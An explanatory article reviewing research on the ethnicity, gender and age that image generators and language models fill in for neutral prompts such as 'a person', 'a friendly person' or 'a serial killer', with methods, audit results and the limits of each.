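# How AI models picture typical people, friendly people and serial killers by ethnicity and gender, and what this shows about their training data

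## How a neutral word can carry an ethnicity and a gender

Language models and image generators regularly supply an ethnicity and a gender that the user never mentioned. The request "a person, photorealistic" specifies no ethnicity, gender or age, but viewers will usually judge all three from the skin, hair and features in a lifelike picture of a face. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) sent this request 400 times to each of two commercial generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. A neutral category is a description that names no ethnicity or gender, such as "a person", "a friendly person" or "a serial killer". A model's default is the ethnicity, gender and age it fills in.

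English grammar lets a writer mention "a boss addressing workers" without specifying the boss's gender, so it is easy to overlook how much a picture has to add. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) discusses two ways an image system could preserve that openness. It could draw something equally vague, such as a stick figure or someone facing away, or return a set of pictures showing many different people. The word "photorealistic" rules out the stick figure. The person could still face away, but Balestri's software detected a face in all 3,200 images generated from this request and three near-synonyms. A single picture also cannot show a range of different people. When the text leaves a detail open, Hutchinson and colleagues expect a model to fall back on correlations in its training data.

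### How the models learn

Engineers train a language model to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word) in huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. After "The serial killer wiped", a trained model might give "his" a probability of 0.5 and "her" a probability of 0.05. These probabilities come from how similar passages continued in the training text, not from a rule someone wrote about the gender of killers. Developers then tune the model to answer users well, a stage called post-training, which can shift the probabilities. A language model can leave gender and ethnicity unspecified more easily than an image generator can, because it can write "they" and never describe a face. But if it gives the person a first name, the name usually implies a gender and often an ethnicity.

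OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021 and trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the English-language internet, according to *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022). The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that one network turns an image into a list of numbers, a second does the same for a text, and both lists are points on the same sphere. Training pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions in the batch. Cosine similarity measures how close two points are; on this sphere, it is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. With two coordinates instead of CLIP's hundreds, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) score 0.6. If captions containing "friendly" mostly accompany pictures of one group,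 the word will tend to end up near that group's faces.

Many text-to-image generators are diffusion models. Engineers add random noise to captioned images and train a network to predict the noise. To make a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the user's text. For *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the finished image from the internal activity of one such generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, after 6, 13 and 21 of its 28 steps. Accuracy stayed roughly level for details that the prompt specified. It tended to rise as the picture formed for details that the prompt omitted, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt was just "capital letter a". The language model could identify layout and lighting early, and it became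 much better at identifying clothing, hair and colours later. The omitted details therefore seem to take shape during generation, from the random noise and whatever the network has learned. Different starting noise gives a different person, so 400 pictures are much better evidence of a default than one.

Commercial products can add another layer called prompt revision, in which a language model rewrites the request before the generator receives it. An outsider who tests such a product measures the combined effect of all the layers.

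### Counting, similarity and ratings

The most direct way to measure an association is to generate many outputs and count how often it appears. Of the 400 pictures that GPT Image 1.5 made for "a person, photorealistic", Balestri's classifier labelled 63.7%, or about 255, as men. This is an estimate of P(man | "a person"), the probability that a picture shows a man given that the user asked for a person. With 400 pictures, the margin of sampling error is about five percentage points either way. Whether 64% is too high depends on the baseline, the distribution we compare it with.

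Similarity tests skip the generating. A researcher takes existing faces from different groups and scores how well a phrase fits each of them in CLIP. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, did this with 18,000 synthetic faces that varied in race, gender, age, smile, lighting and pose, one attribute at a time. That design matters, because in ordinary photographs one group may simply smile more. They also found that raw scores mislead. Even the plain phrase "a photo of a person" fitted Asian women's faces significantly better than any other group's, and Black men's faces significantly worse. They therefore subtract the plain score from the score for the phrase with an adjective. Say a woman's face scores 0.25 for "a photo of a friendly person" and 0.24 for "a photo of a person", while a man's face scores 0.23 and 0.21. The woman's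 raw score for "friendly" is higher, but the adjective adds 0.01 for her and 0.02 for him. (These four numbers are invented.)

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues use a different correction in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024). They subtract everyone else's average score for a phrase from a group's average, then divide by the standard deviation of all the scores. For example, if the group averages 0.25, everyone else averages 0.24 and the standard deviation is 0.02, the result is 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation is sensible because a gap of 0.01 means little without knowing how much scores vary from face to face.

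The remaining method is to ask a model to judge people who differ only in their group. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 211 short biographies, swapped the names in them, and had 19 language models answer yes-or-no questions about the person described. When the question was whether the person was "intelligent", biographies with Asian names received on average about four more yes answers per hundred than the same biographies with white names (a gap of +0.043).

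Names are an imperfect way to indicate a person's ethnicity or gender. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), ten volunteers identified the intended race of 30 test names every time and the intended gender in 97.3% of ratings. But they also assumed that people with the Hispanic names were foreign-born in 95% of ratings, compared with 0% for the other names, so a difference in how models treat Hispanic names could partly reflect how they treat immigrants. The sample was small and recruited by the researchers, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Pronouns are a cleaner way to indicate gender. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) includes one profile, of an employee called Alex Wilson, in which only the pronouns change between he, she and they.

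A rating test can reveal a model's default if it includes a control that states no group. *EconEvals* (2025), for example, measured how patient language models were in financial choices, as an implied interest rate, and gave the user a different name each time. Gemini 3 Pro Preview averaged 13.0% for women's names and 12.3% for men's. With no name it scored 12.0%, which the paper says may be consistent with the model assuming a man. This is weak evidence because the no-name score is below both averages, so adding any name may have raised the score. To address this problem, *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) adds placebo prompts to its comparison of prompts with and without demographic details.

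### The typical member and the best fit

These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Counting estimates P(group | word). A rating is closer to P(word | group), the chance that the model will apply the word to someone from that group. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(group | word) = P(word | group) × P(group) / P(word)

The two measures can disagree because of the term P(group), each group's share of the data. Suppose a model learned from 1,000 captioned portraits, 800 of people from group A and 200 of people from group B, and the captions describe 80 of the As and 40 of the Bs as friendly. A generator that reproduces those proportions will draw an A in 67% of friendly portraits (80 of 120), so a count of its images would suggest that the model pictures a friendly person as an A. But the captions describe 20% of Bs as friendly and only 10% of As, so a rating test on the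 same material should favour B.

In theory, CLIP's score corrects for group size, as the ratings do. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) showed in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* that the similarity which minimises CLIP's training loss is pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how many times more often an image and a text occur together than they would by chance. For a word and a group, this is log[P(group | word) / P(group)], where dividing by P(group) removes the effect of group size. In the example, that gives log(0.67/0.80) = −0.18 for A and log(0.33/0.20) = +0.51 for B. Real CLIP models only approximate this optimum, and Uesaka and colleagues argue that a single point per image cannot capture it adequately, so the correction is probably incomplete.

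Some experiments use counts to measure how closely a model matches a phrase to each group. Hamidieh and colleagues have CLIP retrieve the 100 faces that best match a phrase, then tally their race and gender. The faces come from FairFace, a set of 108,501 photographs that its makers balanced across seven racial groups, so no group can dominate the list just by having more photographs. If CLIP did not associate the phrase with race, each group would supply about 14 of the 100 faces.

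A word can also fit a group well without distinguishing it from other groups. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) had 304 Americans rate how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a given physical attribute. Each participant rated an attribute for only one gender, so they could not compare genders directly. Wan and colleagues separate an attribute's average rating from its "distinctiveness", the gap between the highest average and the second highest. If "brown eyes" scored 5.5 for women and 5.4 for men on their seven-point scale, it would fit women well but barely help a reader tell who is meant. The reverse can happen with rare traits. Hardly anyone in any group is a serial killer, so the term "serial killer" can point firmly to one group while describing almost none of its members.

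The count is the measure that matters for pictures in a textbook or an advertisement, while the fit matters for software that scores individual faces or job applications.

### Who decides what group a face belongs to

A generated face depicts no real person, so it has only a perceived ethnicity and gender. Researchers get these labels from people or from software. The annotators' guide in *A Friendly Face* (2023), a study of image generators, defines "female" as a person who "would likely be perceived as female/feminine", and it has separate options for gender-neutral faces and for pictures that give no information. Balestri uses an automatic classifier that assigns only two genders, and treats its output as a consistent proxy, not ground truth. Crowdworkers labelled the photographs of real people in FairFace, and Wolfe and Caliskan point out that such labels also record how others perceive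 a person, which may differ from how that person identifies.

Race labels are less reliable than gender labels. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a large public set of captioned web images, describes them as more subjective, with fewer distinct visual cues. The categories also vary between studies. FairFace has seven, while Hausladen and colleagues use Asian, Black and white. Mixed ancestry fits none of these lists well, and Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, found that CLIP tends to give such faces the minority group's label. Skin tone is an attractive substitute because it can be measured, but it is not the same as race, and lighting and make-up alter it. Balestri noticed that the generators often gave women blush, which made their measured skin tone darker.

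CLIP's paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), warns that the choice of classes and of the score needed to assign one can also change which labels a model gives to people. Labelling mistakes distort the counts for small groups most. If 8 of 400 pictures show someone who looks Middle Eastern, and a classifier wrongly gives that label to 5% of the other 392, the count comes out near 28. Errors of this size may invalidate a claim that one rare group appears twice as often as another, though a result like "96% white" can still hold.

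### Markedness

Markedness is linguists' term for the habit of naming a trait only when it departs from what people take as normal. Nikolai Trubetzkoy used the idea for pairs of speech sounds in which one has an extra feature, and Roman Jakobson extended it to meaning. "Lion" can cover both sexes, while "lioness" marks the female with an ending, as "woman doctor" does with a whole word. Linda Waugh applied the idea to social groups, and *Marked Personas* (2023) draws on that work in observing that US texts typically mention white people without their race and often label everyone else. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) applies markedness to countries, treating the English prompt that names no country as the unmarked case.

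Linguists disagree about where the unmarked form comes from. Joseph Greenberg attributed it to frequency, while Willi Mayerthaler held that the unmarked category matches the typical attributes of the speaker. These explanations lead to different predictions for a model trained on the web, because the people who write captions may not resemble the people in the pictures.

Markedness also affects what a model learns from captions. If photographers write "a man on a bench" for a white man and "a Black man on a bench" for a Black man, a model will learn the word "man" on its own mostly from white faces and will see few captions that describe someone as "white." Wolfe and Caliskan tested this by having CLIP rank "a photo of a person" against labels that name a race. CLIP ranked the plain label first for 47.9% of white faces and for fewer than 17% of the faces in any other group.

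This can be true even though Hausladen and colleagues found that "a photo of a person" fits Asian women best, because the ranking test compares labels for one face, while the similarity test compares how well different faces fit one label. For example, an Asian woman's face might score 0.26 for "person" and 0.28 for "Asian person", while a white man's might score 0.24 for "person" and 0.23 for "white person". Her face fits "person" better than his does, but CLIP would still rank "Asian person" first for her and "person" first for him.

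## The typical person when no group is named

A default is the mix of people that one model produces for one prompt wording. For "a person", GPT Image 1.5 produces men 64% of the time. Shortening this to "the default is a man" is misleading, though it would do little harm if the share were 99%.

The default person can be very different from the most common real person. More than 60% of the world's population lives in Asia and about half is female, so a generator that drew people at random would usually draw someone from Asia and would draw women about as often as men. Always drawing the most common group would not give a representative sample either. If 60% of a country belonged to group A, every picture would show someone from group A.

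A default is also different from an ideal, although image generators tend to make people good-looking. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 generators with prompts that never mention looks. Most of the prompts name a group, a sex and an occupation. Then 550 US adults rated the attractiveness of some of the images, mixed with photographs of real people, on a scale from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with enough rated images scored higher, from 3.43 for Stable Diffusion 3 to 5.16 for GPT Image 1.5.

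This finding is about how attractive the people are and doesn't show which groups appear when the prompt names none. A group can score high on beauty and still rarely appear. One of the study's automated beauty measures gave its highest scores to the faces generated for "Korean", yet Balestri's classifier found only 6 Asian faces among 3,200 images from neutral prompts.

### The early evidence

From early on, the evidence that AI models picture a person as white has been stronger than the evidence that they picture a person as male. A common summary of this research, that AI models picture a person as a white man, combines the two claims.

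In Wolfe and Caliskan's 2022 ranking test, CLIP chose the plain label "person" much more often for white faces than for others, which supports the claim about ethnicity. According to Balestri, Wolfe and Caliskan also found that CLIP favoured this label for men's faces, and in related work they found that it associates being American with being white. When a CLIP-guided generator started from a picture of a Black person and the prompt named a national identity, it could lighten the person's skin.

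CLIP only scores images, so a ranking test cannot show what a generator would draw. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 136 prompts and made 50 images for each. Each prompt asked for a front-facing photo of a person, a man, a woman or a person of nonbinary gender, and all but four also named one of six continents or 27 countries. To find out whom the unspecified person resembled, they used CLIP to compare each of the 50 images for "a front-facing photo of a person" with each of the 50 images for another prompt, and averaged the 2,500 cosine similarities.

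"A person" scored 0.64 with "a man", 0.59 with "a woman" and 0.41 with "a person of nonbinary gender". It scored 0.71 with a person from Europe and 0.68 with one from North America, but only 0.43 with one from Africa and 0.41 with one from Asia.

The scores compare whole images, including hair, clothing and background, so 0.64 does not mean "64% men". Ghosh and Caliskan checked the scores against human judgments. Pairs that people called "very similar" mostly scored between 0.63 and 0.80, and "somewhat similar" pairs scored between 0.51 and 0.63. The scores for men and women fall just either side of the 0.63 boundary. The gap between Europe and Asia is six times as large as the gap between men and women, which makes it much better evidence of a default.

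The low score for nonbinary people is harder to interpret because it depends on how the generator draws them. If the generator gave every nonbinary person bright hair and piercings, for example, even a balanced set of ordinary men and women would look unlike them.

When a place was named, the default person was not always male. "A person from Egypt" was closer to a woman from Egypt (0.61) than to a man (0.44), and Stable Diffusion showed smaller reversals for Mexico and Bangladesh. A region can also have a default nationality. "A person from Oceania" had a similarity of 0.77 to Australia, 0.74 to New Zealand and 0.31 to Papua New Guinea. Ghosh and Caliskan interpret this as the erasure of Indigenous people. However, Australia is also the most populous country in Oceania, so the default here matches the most common nationality.

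### Four wordings, two generators

Balestri's audit counted people rather than comparing images. It tested Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, as available on 28 January 2026 and at default settings, with four prompts that most English speakers would treat as interchangeable.

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5: men | GPT Image 1.5: mean age | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image: men | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image: mean age |
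|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 33.7 | 13.5% | 24.1 |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 32.9 | 10.2% | 25.3 |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 31.2 | 1.0% | 28.1 |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 29.0 | 0.5% | 28.5 |
| All four | 70.6% | 31.7 | 6.3% | 26.5 |

From the same prompts, Gemini drew women in 93.7% of its images and GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 70.6%. Gemini's share of men never rose above 14% for any wording, but GPT Image 1.5's share differed by more than 70 percentage points between "a human being" and "someone". With 400 images per prompt, that difference is too large to be due to chance. Balestri suggests that the model associates "someone" with women, but this mostly restates the result.

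Both models mostly draw young adults and rarely draw children or old people. In GPT Image 1.5, the prompts that produced more men also produced older people. The average ages for the four prompts are close to what we would get if the model drew men of about 34 and women of about 27 for every prompt, though Balestri does not report age by gender. This explanation does not fit Gemini, where people were oldest for the two prompts that produced almost no men.

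Every prompt included the word "photorealistic", which is one weakness of the design. People seldom use that word for ordinary photographs and often use it for paintings and computer graphics, so it may steer a generator towards a particular kind of polished portrait. All the prompts were also in English.

### How white the default is

The classifier labelled 95.9% of Gemini's faces and 96.9% of GPT Image 1.5's as white. It labelled the rest of Gemini's faces as Latino or Hispanic (42) or Middle Eastern (23), and found no Black or Asian faces in 1,600 images. It labelled the rest of GPT Image 1.5's faces as Black (38), Asian (6) or Latino or Hispanic (6), and none as Middle Eastern.

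These labels came from DeepFace, a free software library, and nobody checked them against human judgments. A classifier limited to one label per face can output "white" even when "Latino" or "Middle Eastern" was a close second. Balestri's skin tone measurements give some reason to worry about this. On the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very pale) to type VI (very dark), about 92% of GPT Image 1.5's faces were types I and II, which fits the label "white" well. But 71% of Gemini's faces for "a person" were type III or darker.

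Balestri attributes this to the blush on many of the women's faces, which may account for some of the difference between women and men. But blush does not easily explain why Gemini's faces were darker for "a person" than for "someone", since both prompts produced at least 99% women. Gemini may have used more make-up or warmer light for one prompt, or the classifier may have labelled some brown-skinned women as white.

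Across the four prompts, about 15% of Gemini's faces had skin type IV or darker. Even if DeepFace wrongly labelled all of them as white, the true share of white faces would be about 81%, provided that its labels for the lighter faces are right. The 96% figure is therefore less certain for Gemini than for GPT Image 1.5, but a large majority of the faces are still white for both models.

Later audits used other prompts and mostly found smaller majorities. Only *EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) seems to contradict Balestri. It asked seven image models for scenes such as a car accident or an apartment fire with a "nearby person", and had three AI models label the skin tone of the person in danger and of the nearest bystander. Medium tones were the most common, at 68% of people in danger and 50% of bystanders. Light tones made up 27% and 43% respectively, and dark tones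 less than 7% of either group.

The two audits contradict each other less than they seem to. In *EmergencyBias*, Tang and colleagues counted points 4 to 6 of a ten-point skin tone scale as medium. Balestri used the Monk Skin Tone scale, which also has ten points, and Gemini's mostly "white" faces averaged between 4.2 and 5.1. If the two scales are roughly comparable, *EmergencyBias* would have counted many of those faces as medium. The audits agree most clearly that dark-skinned people are rare.

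Job prompts also produce white majorities. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion with such prompts, and 59.1% of the 8,000 images showed people who appeared white. The share rose from 56.7% in version 1.5 to 62.0% in version 3 Medium, more than sampling error would explain with 2,000 images per version. Asian people came second at 13% to 18%, while Black people made up 9.7% overall and Indian people 0.7%. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compared generated workers with the US census and found that Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people by 20%. Imagen's pictures of "a person from Baltimore" also showed too few Black people.

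Chinese image models also over-represent white faces, even when the prompts are in Chinese. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found this in all four models it tested, Hunyuan, Kolors, Qwen and Wan2.1. Switching from English to Chinese prompts slightly raised the share of Asian faces in Hunyuan, Qwen and Wan2.1, but it stayed far below the share in China's population. The language of the prompt is therefore at most a small part of the cause.

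An image generator can follow prompts accurately and still have strong defaults, because it has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) sent 1,831 neutral prompts to four generators and had an AI model score how stereotyped the results were, from 0 to 5. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 matched the prompt in 99.6% of its images, the best of the four, and also had the highest stereotype score, 3.49. Google's Nano Banana 2 had the lowest stereotype score, 3.16, but it returned no image for 21.2% of requests, so its score covers only the rest.

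### Ethnicity in written characters

Researchers find the default ethnicity in text by either requiring the model to state it or inferring it from names. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) required the model to state it. They gave five language models 826 sets of answers to a 24-item personality questionnaire and asked for a description of each person, with fields for age, gender, race and five other attributes. They repeated the whole exercise ten times. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

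| Model | White | Women | Men | Non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 88.6% | 90.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.0% | 87.8% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.1% | 22.0% | 77.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Every model made most of its people white. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the smallest white majority, but 34.8% of its people were Asian and none were Black. Each model invented 8,260 people, and only GPT-3.5 made at least 1% of them Black. The characters averaged 28 to 32 years old, and most lived in large American cities, with London the main exception. The American setting might explain part of the white majority, but it cannot explain the near-absence of Black people.

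Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, inferred ethnicity from names. They published the study in 2025 as an extended abstract, *Laissez-Faire Harms*. They sent 100 story prompts about school, work and relationships 1,000 times each to each of five models from 2023, producing 500,000 stories. A typical prompt asks for a story of 100 words or less about "an American student who excels in science class". These prompts specify nationality but not race or gender. CLIP's association between being American and being white suggests that the word "American" could affect the result.

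A person's group can rarely be known for certain from their name, so Shieh and colleagues counted each name in fractions. If 74.9% of people called Sarah are white, each Sarah adds 0.749 to the white total and the rest to other groups. By this method, between 71.0% and 84.1% of characters were white, depending on the model and subject. The median was 1.25 to 1.34 times the white share of the US population.

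These percentages probably understate how often readers would picture a white character. A model that named every character Sarah would score only 74.9% white, although most readers would probably picture a white woman each time. The models did repeat a few names often. In the 75,000 school stories with no difference in power between characters, Sarah appeared 11,699 times and John 5,915 times. Maria, the most common name strongly associated with another group, appeared 550 times.

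The name Maria appeared much more often when the prompt included a character who needed help. In stories about a star student who mentors a struggling one, Maria was the struggling student 13,580 times and the star 364 times. Counting all characters in those stories would make the cast look more diverse, so Shieh and colleagues measured the default only on prompts without such roles.

### How male the default is

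The claim that the default is male holds up much less often. In Balestri's results alone, one generator mostly draws women and another draws men or women depending on the noun. Web images and text skew male, so copying them would not by itself produce Gemini's 94% share of women. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male skew, but has no direct evidence of this.

The scene also affects gender. In *EmergencyBias*, 86% of the people in danger and 69% of the nearest bystanders were male. Tang and colleagues also made matched pictures without an emergency. The average imbalance in those was equivalent to about 65:35, compared with 77:23 in the emergency pictures, so the emergencies account for a good part of the skew.

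Models differed more in the gender balance of the people they pictured than in age or skin tone. Tang and colleagues score each model by how far its images depart from an equal split. For two genders, a score of 10 means 60:40 and 45 means 95:5. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image scored 9.3 and GPT Image 1.5 scored 28.3, while the two open models, Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.1-dev, scored just under 45. Qwen-Image-2 scored 29.0, so models from the same family can differ widely.

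*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* reports that Kolors' default person became clearly male when the prompt was in Chinese instead of English. The other three Chinese models showed no such shift, so, as the paper suggests, the cause is probably specific to how Kolors processes Chinese text.

GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 mostly draw the default person when asked for one software engineer, but they draw a more varied group when asked for a team. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) compared prompts such as "a software engineer debugging a project" with prompts for a team. GPT Image 2's team pictures showed no significant skew toward men. Imagen 4 still drew more men in teams, but the skew was much smaller than in its pictures of one person. Most of the teams also had a mixture of skin tones.

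Gender varies at least as much in text. In *The Personality Trap*, 91% of the people GPT-3.5 generated were women, while Llama 3.2 3B generated only men. All the models received the same questionnaire answers, so the answers can't explain this difference. GPT-4o had produced them by simulating a group of students, 79% of them women, so any hints about gender in the answers should have pushed every model towards women. Repeating the exercise changed each model's gender shares by only a few percentage points.

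GPT-4o made 29% of its characters non-binary, a far higher share than in any real population. Amidei and colleagues then changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that covers aggression and antisocial behaviour. The non-binary share rose to 89% in GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the share of men in Llama 3.1 70B rose from 78% to 94%. The team knows of no research that links this trait to being non-binary, and worries that the models treat non-binary people as disturbed. But the same change gave most models' characters more creative jobs, so the answers may have suggested someone unconventional more than someone dangerous.

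The stories that Shieh and colleagues collected had slightly more women than men, and women's share of the characters was about 1.07 times their share of the US population. GPT-4's school stories were an exception and had more men. Non-binary characters made up less than 0.5% for every model except GPT-3.5, where they reached 3.9% in the school stories.

The best recent evidence of a male default in text comes from stories about animals. Researchers at the University of Washington asked six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to continue a line such as "And then the bear said, 'I must go to the river'" (UW News, *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories*, 2026). In 23,800 responses, 57% of the animals had no gender or a neutral one, 41% were male and 2% were female. Among the animals given a male or female gender, about 95% were male. The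 share of male animals was 65% for GPT-5.1, 63% for Gemini 2.5 and 12% for Olmo 3, an open model that left 85% neutral.

Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, had earlier worked with journalists to give similar lines to 1,300 people, who also made every kind of animal male more often than female. Walsh hypothesizes that AI companies now use neutral wording to avoid gender bias, and that female characters have disappeared as a side effect. This is plausible, but English speakers often call an animal "it", so the 57% may not apply to human characters. Animals also have no ethnicity, so the result bears only on gender.

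### White men as a combination

A model can favour white people and favour men without white men being the majority, so the two traits would normally have to be counted together, but Balestri's totals are lopsided enough to settle the question without a joint count. In GPT Image 1.5's images, 70.6% of the people are men and 96.9% are white, so at least 67.5% must be white men, even if everyone who is not white is a man. In Gemini's images, white men make up at most 6.3% of the people, because that is the share of men of any ethnicity. White men also make up at most 27.5% of the people that GPT Image 1.5 drew for "someone".

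The same arithmetic gives shares for the written personas. All of Llama 3.2 3B's personas were white men, as were at least 77% of Llama 3.1 70B's. White men were also the largest group in GPT-4o, but made up only about 44% of its personas. White women were the largest group in the other two models, making up at least 79% of GPT-3.5's personas and between 50% and 62% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

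## Friendliness and helpfulness

Social psychologists have found that people judge groups largely on two dimensions, warmth (how friendly and moral a group seems) and competence (how able and assertive it seems). This theory is called the stereotype content model, and "friendly" is one of its standard words for high warmth. *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) reports that in the US, rich people are stereotyped as competent but not warm, children as warm but not competent, and homeless people as neither.

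A high warmth rating is therefore not always favorable to a group. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) compared how six language models rated 34 regional identities on warmth and competence. In every model, regions with higher warmth scores tended to have lower competence scores. The rank correlation was strongest in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (−0.56) and was statistically significant in every model except GPT-5.4 (−0.16).

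Surveys of North Americans roughly predict whom a model would link with friendliness if it copied common stereotypes. *A Friendly Face* reports that people in these surveys rate women as warmer than men, older people as warmer than younger people, and white people as warmer than Black people, though they also rate Latino, Asian and Indian people positively. AI models mostly match the prediction about women. When researchers ask language models to rate people, the ratings mostly contradict the prediction about Black people.

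Friendliness and helpfulness also differ, since someone can be good company and still walk past a stranger who needs help. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) cites norms for over 26,000 English words in which trust and sociability are separate parts of warmth.

### Friendly faces

Hausladen and colleagues measured which features of a face raise its warmth score in CLIP. They used 18,000 synthetic faces that another team had made from 100 random starting points. Each starting point gave six faces, one for every combination of three races (Asian, Black and white) and two genders, with everything else as similar as possible. Each face came in 30 versions: the original, nine with a different age, nine with a different smile, seven with different lighting and four with a different pose.

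The warmth score measures how much six adjectives (warm, trustworthy, friendly, honest, likeable and sincere) add, on average, to the fit of a plain phrase such as "a photo of a person". Because it averages all six, it gives no separate result for "friendly". In the raw scores, positive adjectives fitted Asian faces best (an average cosine similarity of 0.241), followed by white faces (0.236) and Black faces (0.232), but much of that gap probably comes from the word "person".

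For some purposes, the raw score is still the right measure. A photo library that uses CLIP to search for "friendly person" would normally rank its pictures by raw score, so the results would reflect the bias in "person" as well as any bias in "friendly".

To find out which features matter most, Hausladen and colleagues compared the scores of paired images that differed in a single feature, using warmth, competence and six other dimensions of social judgment. Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. Scores differed even more between two different faces of the same race and gender. The comparison between smiling and age depends partly on how much each varied in the images, since there is no obvious number of years that equals a broader smile.

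Black women's faces often had the most extreme scores. When they frowned, they scored lowest of any group on seven of the eight dimensions. Their warmth score also rose most steeply as the smile grew, and with the broadest smiles they had the highest competence score of all. Age had an unusual effect on their warmth score, which was highest when they were young, fell in middle age and then rose again, while white women's was highest in middle age.

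The scores for frowning faces do not fit the stereotype of the angry Black woman well, because frowning Black women also scored lowest on the one of the seven dimensions that covers words such as "unfriendly" and "threatening". Both "friendly" and "unfriendly" therefore added less to the fit of their faces than to the fit of anyone else's. Hausladen and colleagues also found that CLIP places adjectives with opposite meanings about as close together as adjectives with similar meanings. For Asian and Black women, a broader smile even raised the score for the unfriendly words. A warmth score may therefore partly measure how well any personality word fits a face.

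The patterns faded when the team repeated the analysis on about 53,000 photographs of real adults from FairFace and another public set, UTKFace. The groups overlapped much more, and the age pattern for Black women was no longer visible. Hausladen and colleagues think that uncontrolled smiles, lighting and poses hide a real bias in such photographs, which is plausible because their own experiment shows how much these features matter. But this also means that the bias is small compared with the ordinary variation between photographs, and part of it could come from something peculiar to the synthetic faces. They tested only one version of CLIP, so testing a second would be a useful check.

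The raw scores still differed by race in the real photographs. When the team ranked FairFace images by how well they matched the trait phrases, Black people's share of the top 1,000 was about a quarter of the target share.

Newer models that can answer questions about pictures also respond strongly to features other than race and gender. *StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026) generated 500 faces with neutral expressions and made about 50 edited versions of each. Six open models then chose one word from each of 25 pairs, such as "friendly" and "unfriendly". The rate at which a model chose the favourable word had an average standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points across age groups, 6.9 across body types, 3.8 across ethnicities and 3.0 across genders.

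Changing the clothing shifted judgments more than any other edit, mostly those about wealth and style and less so those about personality. Old people's faces tended to get less favourable judgments on both warmth and competence, although the surveys predict more favourable ones on warmth.

### Who is likely to help

Ratings of helpfulness are about behaviour instead of looks. For *The Biased Samaritan*, Fagan, Juyaal and colleagues (2025) wrote 103 everyday scenarios in which someone could help another person, and worded each in four ways. Ten language models estimated, on a scale from 1 to 100, how likely the person was to help. In the control prompts the character was just "a person", while the other prompts named a race, gender or age group. The numbers below are averages over the ten models, calculated from the published scores, and describe models that were current in November 2024.

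| Group named in the prompt | Average difference from "a person" | Range across the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.2 | −7.6 to +5.6 |
| Asian | +3.8 | −4.5 to +8.2 |
| Black | +4.7 | −5.9 to +11.2 |
| Native American | +5.6 | −1.7 to +11.0 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | +7.5 | +2.7 to +12.5 |
| Man | −0.5 | −2.5 to +2.1 |
| Woman | +1.8 | +0.5 to +3.4 |
| Non-binary person | +6.7 | −1.2 to +11.8 |
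| Teenager | −2.7 | −5.7 to +0.3 |
| Young adult | +1.3 | 0.0 to +2.7 |
| Middle-aged person | +0.8 | −0.4 to +3.3 |
| Senior | +4.2 | +2.1 to +6.4 |

The gender and age tables appear under each other's headings in the HTML version of the paper. The method also lists Latino people, but the paper gives no results for them.

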